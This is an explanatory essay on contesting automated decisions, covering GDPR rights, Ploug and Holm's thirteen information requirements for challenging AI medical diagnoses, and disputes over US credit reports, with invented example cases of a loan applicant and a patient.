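# Contesting automated decisions on data, bias, performance and the role of the machine

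## What it means to contest an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or substantially shapes. Lenders, employers, insurers, schools and online platforms make such decisions, and hospitals have begun to. Contesting such a decision means claiming, after the fact, that it was wrong or unfair and demanding that someone review it. European Union law gives people a right to do this in some circumstances. It is less clear what a person would need to use this right.

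Suppose a woman applies to an online lender for a €10,000 loan and is refused within seconds. She might object that the lender recorded her annual income as €24,000 instead of €42,000. She might suspect that the system is biased against people like her, or doubt that it can predict who will repay. Or she might object that no person looked at her case. Any of these complaints can be valid when the others are not, since a lender can run correct records through a biased system, and a very accurate system can operate without human oversight.

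Her objections match the four dimensions that the ethicists Ploug and Holm (2020) set out in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* for patients diagnosed with the help of AI. The data dimension covers which personal data went into the decision and where they came from. Bias covers unwarranted differences in how the system treats particular people or groups. Performance covers how often the system is right and how anyone established that. Decisional role covers how software and people divided the decision between them and who answers for it.

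Ploug and Holm wrote about medicine and left open whether their scheme also applies to credit. A doctor has to act in the patient's interest, whereas a lender weighs the applicant's interest against its own. They thought one could reasonably argue for stronger requirements where interests conflict. Their own requirements would then be necessary for a borrower but not enough.

### How a score becomes a refusal

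The lender wants to know whether this woman will repay the loan, which nobody can observe on the day she applies. It does have facts that tend to go along with repayment, such as her age, her salary and how much of her available credit she uses. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the rest of the procedure for this sort of loan. The lender fits a statistical model to its records of past borrowers, whose outcomes it knows. To do this, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as they can. Given the facts about a new applicant, the model returns a score, here an estimated probability that she will repay. The lender grants the loan if the score is above a threshold and refuses it otherwise.

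The past cases do not determine where the threshold should be. Suppose the lender earns €1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses €9,000 on each one that isn't. Lending to someone whose probability of repayment is *p* then brings an expected gain of 1,000*p* − 9,000(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.9. So the lender sets its threshold at 0.9 and rejects an applicant who scores 0.85. This makes commercial sense, but if the scores are accurate, about 85 of every 100 applicants rejected at that score would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues call the choice of threshold an ethical decision, because whoever makes it accepts a certain risk of wrong decisions on other people's behalf.

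The applicant's objections concern different points in this procedure. A wrong income figure enters before the model runs, and even a flawless model will turn it into a wrong score. Bias often comes from the past cases, if they include few people like her or record earlier unfair treatment. Performance can be poor even when a model closely fits past borrowers, because the population has changed or because the model has learned a coincidental pattern in the records. The machine's role in the decision depends on whether the score triggers the refusal by itself or goes to a loan officer who is free to depart from it.

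She also cannot prove her real claim, which is that she would have repaid the loan. Because the lender refused her, neither of them will ever find out, however open the lender is.

### Contestation, recourse and explanation

Suppose the lender now writes that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €30,000. An explanation here means an account, given to the person, of how or why a decision was made. This one is a counterfactual explanation because it describes a small change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. She can use it in two different ways.

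If she thinks the lender had its facts right and judged her correctly, she can look for better-paid work and apply again next year. Researchers use the term recourse for advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as forward-looking, and as cooperative because the person assumes nothing was wrong with the decision. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, good recourse changes the lender's answer and also makes her someone who will repay.

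But she already earns €42,000. For her the letter is evidence that the lender has the wrong figure, and the sensible reply is to send a payslip and demand a review. This is contestation, which means trying to change a past decision that may have been wrong. Huang and Grote call the relationship adversarial, and they point out that a company may prefer its customers not to find its errors, because their discovery can damage trust in the company or expose it to liability.

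The letter helped her only because it happened to mention income. The lender could have truthfully written instead that she would have got the loan with one fewer credit card. She would then have cancelled a card and learned nothing about the error. An explanation can therefore be true, easy to follow and useful for recourse without helping her contest the decision. She also doesn't always need an explanation. A printout of the record showing €24,000 would help her more than any account of the model. Huang and Grote prefer the term "information", because a figure for how uncertain the model was about her case may support a challenge even though it explains nothing.

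Huang and Grote separate the evidence that should start a review from the evidence that should overturn the decision, and they tie contestability to the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues, whose formal definitions concern reversal, require more. The applicant's payslip may well meet both standards, provided that the corrected income lifts her score above the threshold. A statistic suggesting that the lender refuses people like her unusually often might justify a second look at her file without showing that her own refusal was wrong.

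Huang and Grote also distinguish contestation from what they call justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Experts establish justification from the model's overall track record, and the burden of proof lies with its developers and users. In contestation, the applicant bears the burden, and the subject is one decision. The distinction is useful because a system with an excellent record can still be wrong about her, and one such error does not show that the system is unfit for use. But the distinction fits poorly with Ploug and Holm's scheme. Much of what they would have a patient learn about bias and performance describes the system as a whole, so under Huang and Grote's distinction it belongs largely to justification. The cases in credit, hiring and schools will have to show whether such general facts can help one person overturn one decision.

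Much of the literature on contestability concerns the period when engineers are still building the system. *Designing contestability* (Hirsch et al., 2017), a paper on machine learning in mental health, recommends that developers introduce a system in phases and improve its accuracy with feedback from expert users. It also recommends letting those users record disagreement and trace a summary measure back to what produced it. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) argues that challenging a decision afterwards does not always protect people well. Among other things, it proposes that software give a human decision-maker several options and require an active choice, instead of presenting one result to confirm. *Contestable AI by design* (Alfrink et al., 2023) combines such ideas into a framework. *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* (Maoro and Geierhos,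 2025) summarises that framework as running from built-in safeguards and interactive controls to channels for requesting human review and tools for outside scrutiny. Ploug and Holm object that this kind of design comes before any decision about a particular person, and so leaves open what that person may demand afterwards. Design and later challenges still depend on each other, since an applicant cannot obtain a record if the lender's engineers did not arrange to keep it.

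### What the GDPR grants the applicant

In the EU, her claims after the refusal rest largely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Under the regulation, the lender is the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and she is the "data subject".

The lender must tell her that it uses automated decision-making, and must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" along with the significance and likely consequences for her. Article 13(2)(f) imposes this duty when the lender collects data from her directly, and Article 14(2)(g) when it gets them elsewhere, for instance from a credit agency. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to the same information on request. Article 15 also entitles her to the personal data themselves and, where she did not supply them, to whatever the lender knows about their source.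 She would discover the €24,000 this way. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection regulators, expects the information about logic to help people contest decisions. But *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) reports that the Board has in mind generic information about the considerations that enter into decisions and their weight "on a general level".

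Article 16 gives her a right to rectification, so she can require the lender to correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data. The right also applies outside finance. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* (2026) cites a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that obliged authorities to correct the gender data they held on a trans refugee. But Article 16 does not require a new decision, so the lender can change €24,000 to €42,000 in its files and leave the refusal in place.

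Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, covers the decision itself. It grants a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Van Kolfschooten treats the article as a default prohibition, although it is worded as a right. Under its three exceptions, a solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where the lender relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give her at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Where the lender relies on a law authorising the decision, that law must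 provide the safeguards. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data, Article 22(4) also requires suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The lender cannot escape it by having a clerk press a button, because the Board requires meaningful human involvement, which means that a competent person with the authority to change the decision takes part in it. If a loan officer did weigh the case, Article 22(3) does not apply, and the applicant keeps her rights of access and rectification but has no right under that article to contest the decision. Her right to contest therefore depends on whether her complaint that nobody looked at her file is true. She may have no means of checking this. Van Kolfschooten observes that patients often cannot find out whether a decision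 about them was automated.

The rights in Article 22(3) are also weaker than they sound. On van Kolfschooten's reading, a request for human intervention is not a request for a different outcome, and nobody has a duty to act on the applicant's point of view. A lender might even settle her challenge automatically, since the right to contest does not seem to require a human.

Article 22 itself also does not mention a right to an explanation. Recital 71 in the preamble does, but a recital guides the interpretation of the articles and is not binding by itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi accept such a right only in a very restricted form, while Goodman and Flaxman find a solid one in the duty to give information about the logic involved. Selbst and Powles argue for a flexible right that depends on what the person needs the explanation for, such as contesting a decision. The Court of Justice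 took up the matter in 2025, in a case about credit scoring.

Some of these provisions may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The governments of the member states, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, were more cautious. According to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), their April compromise draft kept the prohibition and clarified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken the decision. The rules on access requests may also change. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec, whose study for the European Trade Union Institute is covered in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), fear that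 employers could refuse requests from workers who want their data as evidence for a dispute. The Council's position of 21 October 2026 looks narrower on this point, since the example in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) is of someone who sends repeated, near-identical requests solely to cause harm. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) appeared, and the articles stay as they are until the institutions agree on a text.

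Kaminski and Urban, in a 2021 article that Freiesleben and colleagues quote, call the GDPR's right to contest "barely articulated". Article 22(3) does not specify what evidence the applicant must bring, who must hear her, or when the lender must change its decision. In *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022), Bayamlioğlu treats the right as a guarantee of due process and infers duties of transparency from it, reasoning that people cannot answer a case they cannot see. Ploug and Holm similarly call a bare right to contest "empty", because merely being allowed to disagree helps no one. They read the GDPR's demand for explanation as a demand for whatever a person needs to contest effectively. They say a patient facing an AI diagnosis needs thirteen pieces of information.

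## Thirteen things a patient may need to know about an AI diagnosis

Eva, an invented patient of 61, goes to a hospital for a chest scan. The regional lung cancer screening programme invited her because her family doctor's records show thirty years of heavy smoking. Eva has never smoked, but someone typed another patient's history into her file. Software analyses the scan together with some facts from her records and returns "probable lung cancer", and a radiologist agrees.

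The hospital could tell the patient only that a machine reached the diagnosis from her health data, which would leave her nothing to dispute. It could also try to show that lung cancer is scientifically the best explanation of all her signs and symptoms, which is more than she needs to object. Ploug and Holm look for a standard between these extremes. They ask what a patient might want to challenge, which of her interests the challenge would protect, and what she would have to know to make it.

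### The requirements applied to one patient

The table lists their thirteen requirements with the answers Eva might receive.

| No. | Dimension | Information owed | Answer Eva might receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data | Types of personal data used | Chest scan, age, sex, smoking history |
| 2 | Data | Sources of those data | This hospital's scanner; her family doctor's records |
| 3 | Bias | Data the developer used for training | 40,000 chest scans from two hospitals, 70% of them from men |
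| 4 | Bias | Who labelled the training data | Three radiologists, who marked each scan as cancer or no cancer |
| 5 | Bias | Tests for bias | The developer compared error rates by age but not by sex |
| 6 | Performance | How well the system performs | It flags 90% of people with lung cancer and clears 90% of people without it |
| 7 | Performance | How the developer measured this | A test on 5,000 other scans from the same two hospitals, half of them from people with cancer |
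| 8 | Performance | Key inputs behind the diagnosis | A 9 mm nodule (a small round spot) in the right lung; thirty years of smoking |
| 9 | Performance | Alternatives and their probabilities | Scar from an old infection, 35%; benign growth, 10%; against 55% for cancer |
| 10 | Performance | What would lead to reconsideration | A second scan after three months that shows no growth |
| 11 | Decisional role | What the software did | It analysed the scan first and proposed the diagnosis |
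| 12 | Decisional role | What people did | A radiologist saw the proposal, looked at the scan and agreed |
| 13 | Decisional role | Who is responsible | The hospital |

Ploug and Holm ground the two items on data in a right to privacy and a right to protect oneself against harm. A patient may object that the hospital used sensitive information at all, or that the information is outdated, one-sided, incomplete or wrong. She needs to know the source because both sensitivity and quality can depend on it. But these two items cover only the types and sources of data. Eva would learn from them that the system used a smoking history from her family doctor, but not that the history records thirty years of smoking. She discovers the mistake only because smoking also appears among the key inputs in item 8. If the wrong entry had not been a key input, she would have needed to see the record itself.

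The three items on bias support a patient's right to protect themselves against discrimination. Ploug and Holm cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a widely used prediction algorithm with a racial bias. Correcting the bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7 to 46.5. Bias can come from the choice of training cases and from the people who label them, since a system learns their errors and prejudices along with their knowledge. Before hospitals use a system, its developer can compare its results across different groups, but only for the characteristics someone has thought to include.

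Eva's answers give her some reason to suspect bias, because most of the training scans came from men and the developer never compared error rates by sex. But they do not show that the system misjudged her own scan. Ploug and Holm add that if the three disclosures support a plausible general claim of bias, she may sometimes have a right to an investigation of her own case.

The investigators could change "female" to "male" in her data, run the system again and see whether the result changes. They could also compare the diagnosis with the output of an older or different system, or with the judgement of doctors who have not seen the diagnosis. The first test is easy to run but can miss a great deal. If the system learned too little about women's lungs, it may misread Eva's scan whichever sex the hospital enters. Ploug and Holm accept that no such testing is exhaustive.

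The software's role in the decision matters for protection from harm, because the way a hospital divides the work between software and doctors affects the quality of the diagnosis. A hospital may use software to screen patients before a doctor sees them, to supply one input among several, to make a diagnosis that a doctor only ratifies, or to give a second opinion. Ploug and Holm point to evidence that such software can improve doctors' performance, and to other evidence that doctors come to rely on it too much and lose skills. Eva learns from items 11 and 12 that her radiologist saw the software's proposal before looking at the scan. She could reasonably ask for a reading by someone who has not seen the proposal. She learns from item 13 who is responsible if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

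### What a 90% accuracy figure leaves out

Five items cover the system's performance, and they also serve to protect patients from harm. The most obvious one, accuracy, is the easiest to misunderstand. If the hospital tells Eva that the system is 90% accurate, she will probably conclude that she has a 90% chance of having cancer.

Two different rates lie behind the figure. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. Both are 90% here. Now suppose that 1% of the people who come for screening have lung cancer. Of every 10,000 people, 100 have it, and the system flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900, which makes 990. So 1,080 people receive a positive result and 90 of them have cancer:

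(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

About 8% of positive results are true. False positives outnumber true positives eleven to one because far more of the people screened are healthy than have cancer. If doctors used the same system only on patients with symptoms that suggested cancer, and 30% of them had it, about 79% of positive results would be true. Overall accuracy can mislead even more, since a program that labelled everyone healthy would be correct for 99% of the people screened but would never find a cancer.

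Ploug and Holm ask for more than one number. They describe performance in terms of true and false positives and negatives, and item 7 covers the size and composition of the test. Composition matters for Eva because the developer tested the system on 5,000 scans, half of which showed cancer. The system flagged 2,250 people correctly and 250 wrongly, so 90% of the positive results in the test were true. That figure would be accurate, but it would badly mislead her if she didn't know the composition of the test. None of the thirteen items explicitly requires the hospital to state how common the disease is among the people it screens, and she needs that number to work out what her result means.

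The 55% in item 9 is the system's estimate for Eva in particular, whereas the 8% is an average over everyone the system flags, including people with quite low scores. She can rely on the 55% only if about 55 of every 100 people who receive that score turn out to have cancer. That is far from certain, because medical machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident, as Hatherley (2024) points out in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. Eva's estimate also depends on somebody else's smoking history.

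Even a well-presented error rate would give Eva little basis for contesting her diagnosis. Ploug and Holm say that contesting a diagnosis merely because the system may perform poorly "makes little sense", since it does not identify what the doctors should have considered instead. They therefore add the key inputs, the alternatives and the conditions for reconsideration to what a patient may need to know. With these, Eva can say that one of the two main grounds for the diagnosis is false, that a scar was the next most likely explanation, and that a second scan would help to decide between a scar and the original diagnosis.

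Some systems keep learning after a hospital installs them, so their performance and biases can change. Ploug and Holm think the requirements still apply, since the hospital can report how the system performed when it was introduced and when it was last tested.

### Who has to tell her, and when

In every case, Ploug and Holm require the doctor to tell the patient that an AI system gave advice and that the doctor used it. The hospital has to provide the rest of the thirteen items only if a patient challenges the advice. Ploug and Holm expect most patients to accept their doctor's explanation.

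Developers and hospitals must nevertheless be able to supply all of it from the start. Hospitals must also train their staff to pass the information on and to help patients understand whether they have good grounds for a challenge. This last task is delicate because a hospital employee is then advising a patient on a complaint against the hospital.

Some legislators have adopted parts of this scheme. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires disclosure whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care. The EU's AI Act has required it since 2 August 2026 where a patient interacts directly with an AI system, which Eva did not. Quebec's health information law entitles patients to more information. *The Right to Explanation in AI* explains that a patient there can ask for the information behind a decision and for the reasons and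 principal factors, and can put her case to a member of staff who is able to review it. These rights roughly cover items 1 and 8 and add the possibility of review, but they don't cover bias or error rates. They also apply only to decisions "based exclusively on automated processing", so they would not help Eva, whose radiologist looked at the scan.

Hatherley rejects even the one duty that Ploug and Holm say is owed to every patient, and argues that a doctor who says nothing about using a decision-support system does no wrong. If a system is unreliable or biased, the hospital should repair it, restrict it or stop using it, and telling patients about the danger does not solve the problem. Disclosure may even do harm, because developers and hospitals can use it to avoid responsibility once a patient has been told and has not objected. Hatherley also considers the argument that patients have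 a right to refuse the AI and must know about it to do so. Ploug and Holm defended such a right in another paper, on the ground that patients may act on rational concerns about the future of society. Hatherley replies that this would entitle patients to refuse any health care practice they have rational concerns about.

The worry about accountability is serious, and telling patients that an AI system took part does not address it. But the objection to a right to refuse AI does not apply to a right to contest a diagnosis. Eva wants the hospital to correct a diagnosis, not to keep AI out of her care, and she will never ask about the software's inputs if she does not know software was used. She would need to know this even if the system had been tested for safety before use, because a well-tested system would still have gone wrong on her false smoking history. Item 13 also helps prevent the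 evasion that Hatherley fears by requiring the hospital to say who is responsible.

All thirteen items concern information, and none obliges anyone to change the diagnosis. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, go further and propose a right to an independent second opinion. A patient can already protect herself to some extent by withholding consent or insisting on a human diagnosis, but she then loses whatever benefit the system offers, and its error stays uncorrected. A second opinion avoids both problems. They argue that the health care system should be its main provider, and that another AI system could give it if independent of the first. An AI second opinion might be quick enough for emergencies, when there is no time to find another doctor. But it would not be human review, and someone would need to check that the two systems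 are independent, since systems that learned from the same scans may well make the same mistakes.

### Do the requirements ask too much?

Researchers sometimes demand simulatability, which means that a person can take a model's inputs and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Nobody can do this for a deep network, which passes its inputs through many layers of simple computing units. A hospital bound by this standard would have to give up some of the best-performing systems.

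Ploug and Holm ask for much less. Most of their items are facts about how people built, tested and used the system, which a developer or hospital can write down without examining the model's internal workings. They conclude that contestability costs money, for records and for training staff, but does not reduce the system's performance. The argument is strong for those items. It is weaker for item 9, because a system that returns a single diagnosis with no probabilities would need some modification, and weakest for item 8.

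#### Can a hospital report the key inputs of a deep network?

Item 8 requires the hospital to name the inputs that led to the diagnosis. Anyone could read these off a short scoring formula, but for a deep network the hospital needs a separate method to estimate them. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) reviews the usual methods. LIME makes many small changes to the inputs around one output, records the resulting outputs, and fits a simple formula to the results. Relevance propagation works backwards from the output through the layers, giving each input a score. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. In Eva's case it might colour the area around the nodule without showing whether the system responded to the nodule's size, its edge or something else in that area.

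All of these methods simplify. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) repeats the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanatory model that matched the original perfectly would be the same model. The doctor then simplifies again for the patient. Ploug and Holm add that the methods mostly describe how a system classifies cases in general, not why it reached one particular result. That seems too sweeping, since LIME and heat maps both start from a single case. Their related complaint that most AI systems don't explicitly compare a diagnosis with other possibilities is stronger. A doctor who diagnoses cancer has normally made that comparison and can say why a scar is less likely. The hospital can give Eva the 35% for a scar but can't give her a reason for it.

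For some inputs, the hospital can test the effect more directly by deleting the thirty years of smoking, running the system again and reporting the new result. If the probability of cancer falls from 55% to 20%, Eva knows without any approximation that the error mattered. This works for separate facts in a record, but much less well for the thousands of points that make up a scan. A hospital can therefore meet item 8 honestly if it reports what it tested and presents the rest as an estimate. If patients had a right to the network's exact reasons, the conflict with performance might return. It need not, because Rudin also disputes the belief that accuracy and interpretability always conflict.

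#### Does the list hold software to a higher standard than doctors?

Doctors are biased and make mistakes too, and they cannot fully reconstruct their own reasoning. Ploug and Holm therefore argue that patients should be able to contest human diagnoses as well. The requirements would have to differ, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data, but Ploug and Holm do not list them.

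This answers the charge only in principle. As things stand, Eva could demand error rates and bias test results for the software but not for the radiologist. Hatherley calls it inconsistent to require doctors to disclose the risk of algorithmic bias but not the risk of their own. One reply is that software's biases do more damage because it is opaque and people stop checking it. Hatherley answers that experts often distrust algorithms and prefer their own judgement, so a doctor may be more likely to act on a personal prejudice than on a biased output. Another reply, which Hatherley attributes to Ploug and Holm, is that professional training, teamwork and the threat of lawsuits already restrain human bias. Hatherley doubts that these restraints work very well and thinks many apply to software too.

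Neither side has shown which bias harms patients more, but the case for the list does not depend on the answer. A developer can run a system on thousands of scans and count its errors, which is seldom possible for one radiologist, and it is reasonable to ask for information that somebody can produce. It would be unfair, though, to treat the software's known error rate as a reason to prefer a doctor whose error rate nobody has measured.

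### What patients want to know

The philosopher John Passmore observed in 1962 that if an adult asks why Jones died, "All men are mortal" explains nothing, because the adult already knows that. Ploug and Holm use the example in their 2025 paper to argue that current concepts of AI explainability miss patients' interests. An explanation's value depends on what puzzles the person who asked for it. A patient may want to know how certain the diagnosis is before making a serious decision. She may be surprised because a neighbour with the same symptoms had something else. Or she may suspect that something is wrong, in which case she probably wants to contest the diagnosis as well as understand it. A ranking of input features might help in each case, but it would rarely answer her question completely.

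They list questions such a patient could reasonably ask, and all but two match the thirteen items. The exceptions are whether the company that developed the system has a conflict of interest, and why the doctor followed or rejected the AI's advice. Eva would learn from item 12 that a radiologist agreed with the software, but not why, and she would need his reasons to argue with him.

Gerdes doubts that patients can use a list like this. She discusses the 2022 version of the framework, which has fourteen requirements and adds conditions on the right itself. The right must rest on moral values, protect patients effectively, be proportionate to the burdens it places on others, and follow from a general right to contest medical decisions. The effectiveness condition rules out empty statements, such as that a clinic uses AI, and the proportionality condition rules out demands for information that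 would make medical AI impossible to develop or use. The 2022 version also requires hospitals to present the information in a form that patients can handle. Gerdes welcomes this but thinks the framework still suits experts better. Even a patient who knows data science may be unable to judge whether a developer chose its clinical data well, and a patient who has just heard that she may have cancer already has a lot to take in. Gerdes would rather see hospital managers and clinical researchers use the list to assess systems.

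Most people surveyed want to be told when AI is used in their care. In a survey of 2,021 American adults, *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 62.7% called it "very true" that notification was important to them, and only 4.8% did not find it important. In the German survey *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, about 81% of patients wanted to know when AI had a part in diagnosis and 75% when it had a part in treatment decisions, but only 45% when it set the order in which a clinic saw its patients. Some patients in *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy*, however, regarded the software as one more tool and thought that information about it would only raise more questions. Physicians in the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical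 Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* feared that compulsory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to their own paperwork. Giving everyone a short notice, and more information to those who ask, fits this evidence fairly well.

Patients' own questions about medical AI overlap with the thirteen items and go beyond them. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, ran online focus groups with 42 American patients. The participants asked about training data, past performance, and how the software would affect decisions about their care. They also wanted to know who made it, who oversees it, whether anyone would share or sell their data, and what it would cost them. None of those last four questions is explicitly in the 2020 list. Nearly 79% of participants thought AI software needed a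 label, though some feared that a label would confuse people or oversimplify. The group was unusually well educated, with 34 of the 42 holding at least a bachelor's degree, so the findings may overstate how much detail patients in general want.

Karger (2026) held discussions with 34 mostly well-educated patients in Germany for *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*. They wanted to know the types of training data and the system's accuracy, though they admitted that as laypeople they could not judge its quality. They split about evenly over the inner workings. One group did not mind a black box if it had proved superior, while the other wanted someone to be able to reconstruct how the system had reached its result, so that errors could be cleared up and responsibility assigned. One participant asked why people demand 98 or 99% accuracy from a machine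 without first asking how accurate humans are. Medical professionals seem to care even less about the inner workings. The French study *The Black Box and the Physician* found them far more concerned with training data and validation.

A large experiment suggests which facts influence people most. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash and to choose between two visits at which AI would diagnose it. Each person made six choices, and the researchers varied the features of the visits at random. An AI that performed better than a specialist raised the probability of choosing a visit by 32.5 percentage points compared with one that performed worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points, and approval by the American regulator,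 the FDA, added 11.1. Training data representative of the US population added 11.9 points compared with no information about the data. But when people read that the training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy patients, they were no less willing to choose the visit than when they read nothing about the data.

That last result matters for item 3. Perhaps people assume the worst when nobody tells them about the data, or they do not see how skewed data could affect their own diagnosis. If the second explanation is right, telling Eva only that 70% of the scans came from men will not prompt her to ask for an investigation, and someone will have to explain why it matters. However, the experiment measured what people would accept, and a patient who accepts a system beforehand may still want to challenge its result.

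Patients mostly expect that explanation to come from their doctor. Participants in Stroud and colleagues' groups often wanted to hear about the software from a doctor or another member of their care team. Participants in Karger's groups wanted the doctor to reach an independent diagnosis, and feared that in practice doctors would accept the software's result without scrutiny. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, studied patients and physicians at a Belgian hospital. Some patients wanted more information so that they could take part in decisions, and others preferred to leave decisions to their doctor. The patients consistently held the physician responsible, and found errors by AI less acceptable than errors by doctors.

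Gerdes is probably right that few patients could use the thirteen items on their own, but a patient with a capable doctor does not have to. The doctor can see that a smoking history is wrong, knows how a prevalence of 1% affects the reliability of a positive result, and has a duty to act in the patient's interest. Lenders and courts have no such duty, which is why Ploug and Holm thought their list might not be enough outside medicine. A refused borrower can receive all thirteen answers and still have nobody to help her find the wrong ones. Ploug has since begun to study banking and asylum decisions, and says in *CONTESTABLE (AI)* that the information people need there "may not be the same".

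## Disputing the data in American credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 entitles American borrowers to see and dispute the records that lenders consult, but borrowers have to find the errors themselves. The Act has thus long been a practical test of contesting automated decisions on their data. The three largest credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect these records from suppliers such as banks, card companies and debt collectors, and sell them as credit reports to lenders, employers and landlords. A lender therefore bases its decision on data that a supplier produced and a bureau stores.

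### From the refusal to the corrected record

Suppose a lender refuses Dana a car loan because her credit report shows an unpaid card debt of $6,000. But the bank accepted $4,000 as full settlement two years ago, and Dana still has the letter confirming it.

When a lender decides against an applicant wholly or partly because of a credit report, it must send her an adverse action notice saying so. The notice must name the bureau, give any credit score the lender used, and tell her that she may dispute the report's contents and has 60 days to request a free copy. This duty applies whether software or a loan officer made the decision, so she does not have to establish how the lender divided the work between them, as she would under Article 22 of the GDPR.

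The free report shows Dana the entry itself, with the $6,000 and the name of the bank, which is more than Ploug and Holm's two items on data would give her. She can now send her letter to the bureau, the bank or both. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, says in *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* that fixing an error generally means contacting both.

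Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the bureau has 30 days to conduct a free "reasonable reinvestigation", and up to 15 more if Dana sends further relevant information in that time. Within five business days it must notify the bank and pass on all the relevant information she supplied. It may drop a dispute it reasonably considers frivolous, for instance because she sent too little information, but it must then tell her why and what is missing. The bank must also investigate, generally within 30 days. If it finds its data were wrong or cannot verify them, it must correct or remove them and inform all three bureaus, as Sichelman explains in *How to Resolve Issues in a Homebuyer's Credit Report*.

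The bureau must correct or delete any item that proves inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. The last condition helps Dana a good deal, because if the bank has lost its records, the bureau must delete the entry even if she has lost her letter too. Huang and Grote put the burden of proof in contesting a decision on the applicant, but here the law shifts part of it to the companies that hold the data.

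The bureau must send Dana the result in writing, with a revised report, within five business days of finishing the investigation. She can also ask how the bureau checked the entry and whom it contacted. If the entry stays, she may add a short statement of her side, which the bureau must include or summarise in later reports that contain the entry. The bureau may restore a deleted entry only if the supplier certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and it must notify her if it does so.

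The bureau must also notify earlier recipients of a deletion, but only if Dana asks and names them. She can name anyone who received the report in the previous six months, or in the previous two years if it was for employment purposes. The lender that refused her can learn of the mistake this way, but the procedure doesn't require it to reconsider her application.

### How often reports are wrong

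The best-known measurement of errors dates back to December 2012, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported to Congress on 1,001 volunteers who had reviewed their reports from all three bureaus with a study associate. According to the law firm Hunton, 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score. The researchers encouraged them to dispute such errors through the Act's ordinary procedure. The FTC had Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, rescore the reports with possible errors. After the disputes, the FTC compared the original reports with new ones. About one in five participants had an error that a bureau corrected. The corrections moved about 5% of participants into a better credit tier, which could have meant better loan terms.

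The study treated an error as confirmed when a bureau changed the report after a dispute. This test is imperfect because bureaus must delete true entries that a supplier fails to verify and may keep false ones that a supplier confirms. The volunteers had expert help finding errors, which most people lack.

Complaints have risen sharply since then, but they don't measure the error rate. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025. In 2019 the agency received 352,400 complaints about all financial products. Errors can hardly have increased that fast. One person can complain about up to four companies in a single session, and the CFPB attributes part of the growth to credit repair firms and advice on social media. It says language models and AI agents complicate matters further.

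Companies closed 40% of the credit reporting complaints sent to them in 2025 with relief other than money, such as a correction, and 51% with only an explanation. Results differed widely between the bureaus. ProPublica (2026) found that Experian had resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. By October 2025, TransUnion was providing relief about half as often as it had before that summer. Equifax showed no similar decline. It had settled with the CFPB in January 2025, paying $15 million and accepting binding requirements for how it handles disputes.

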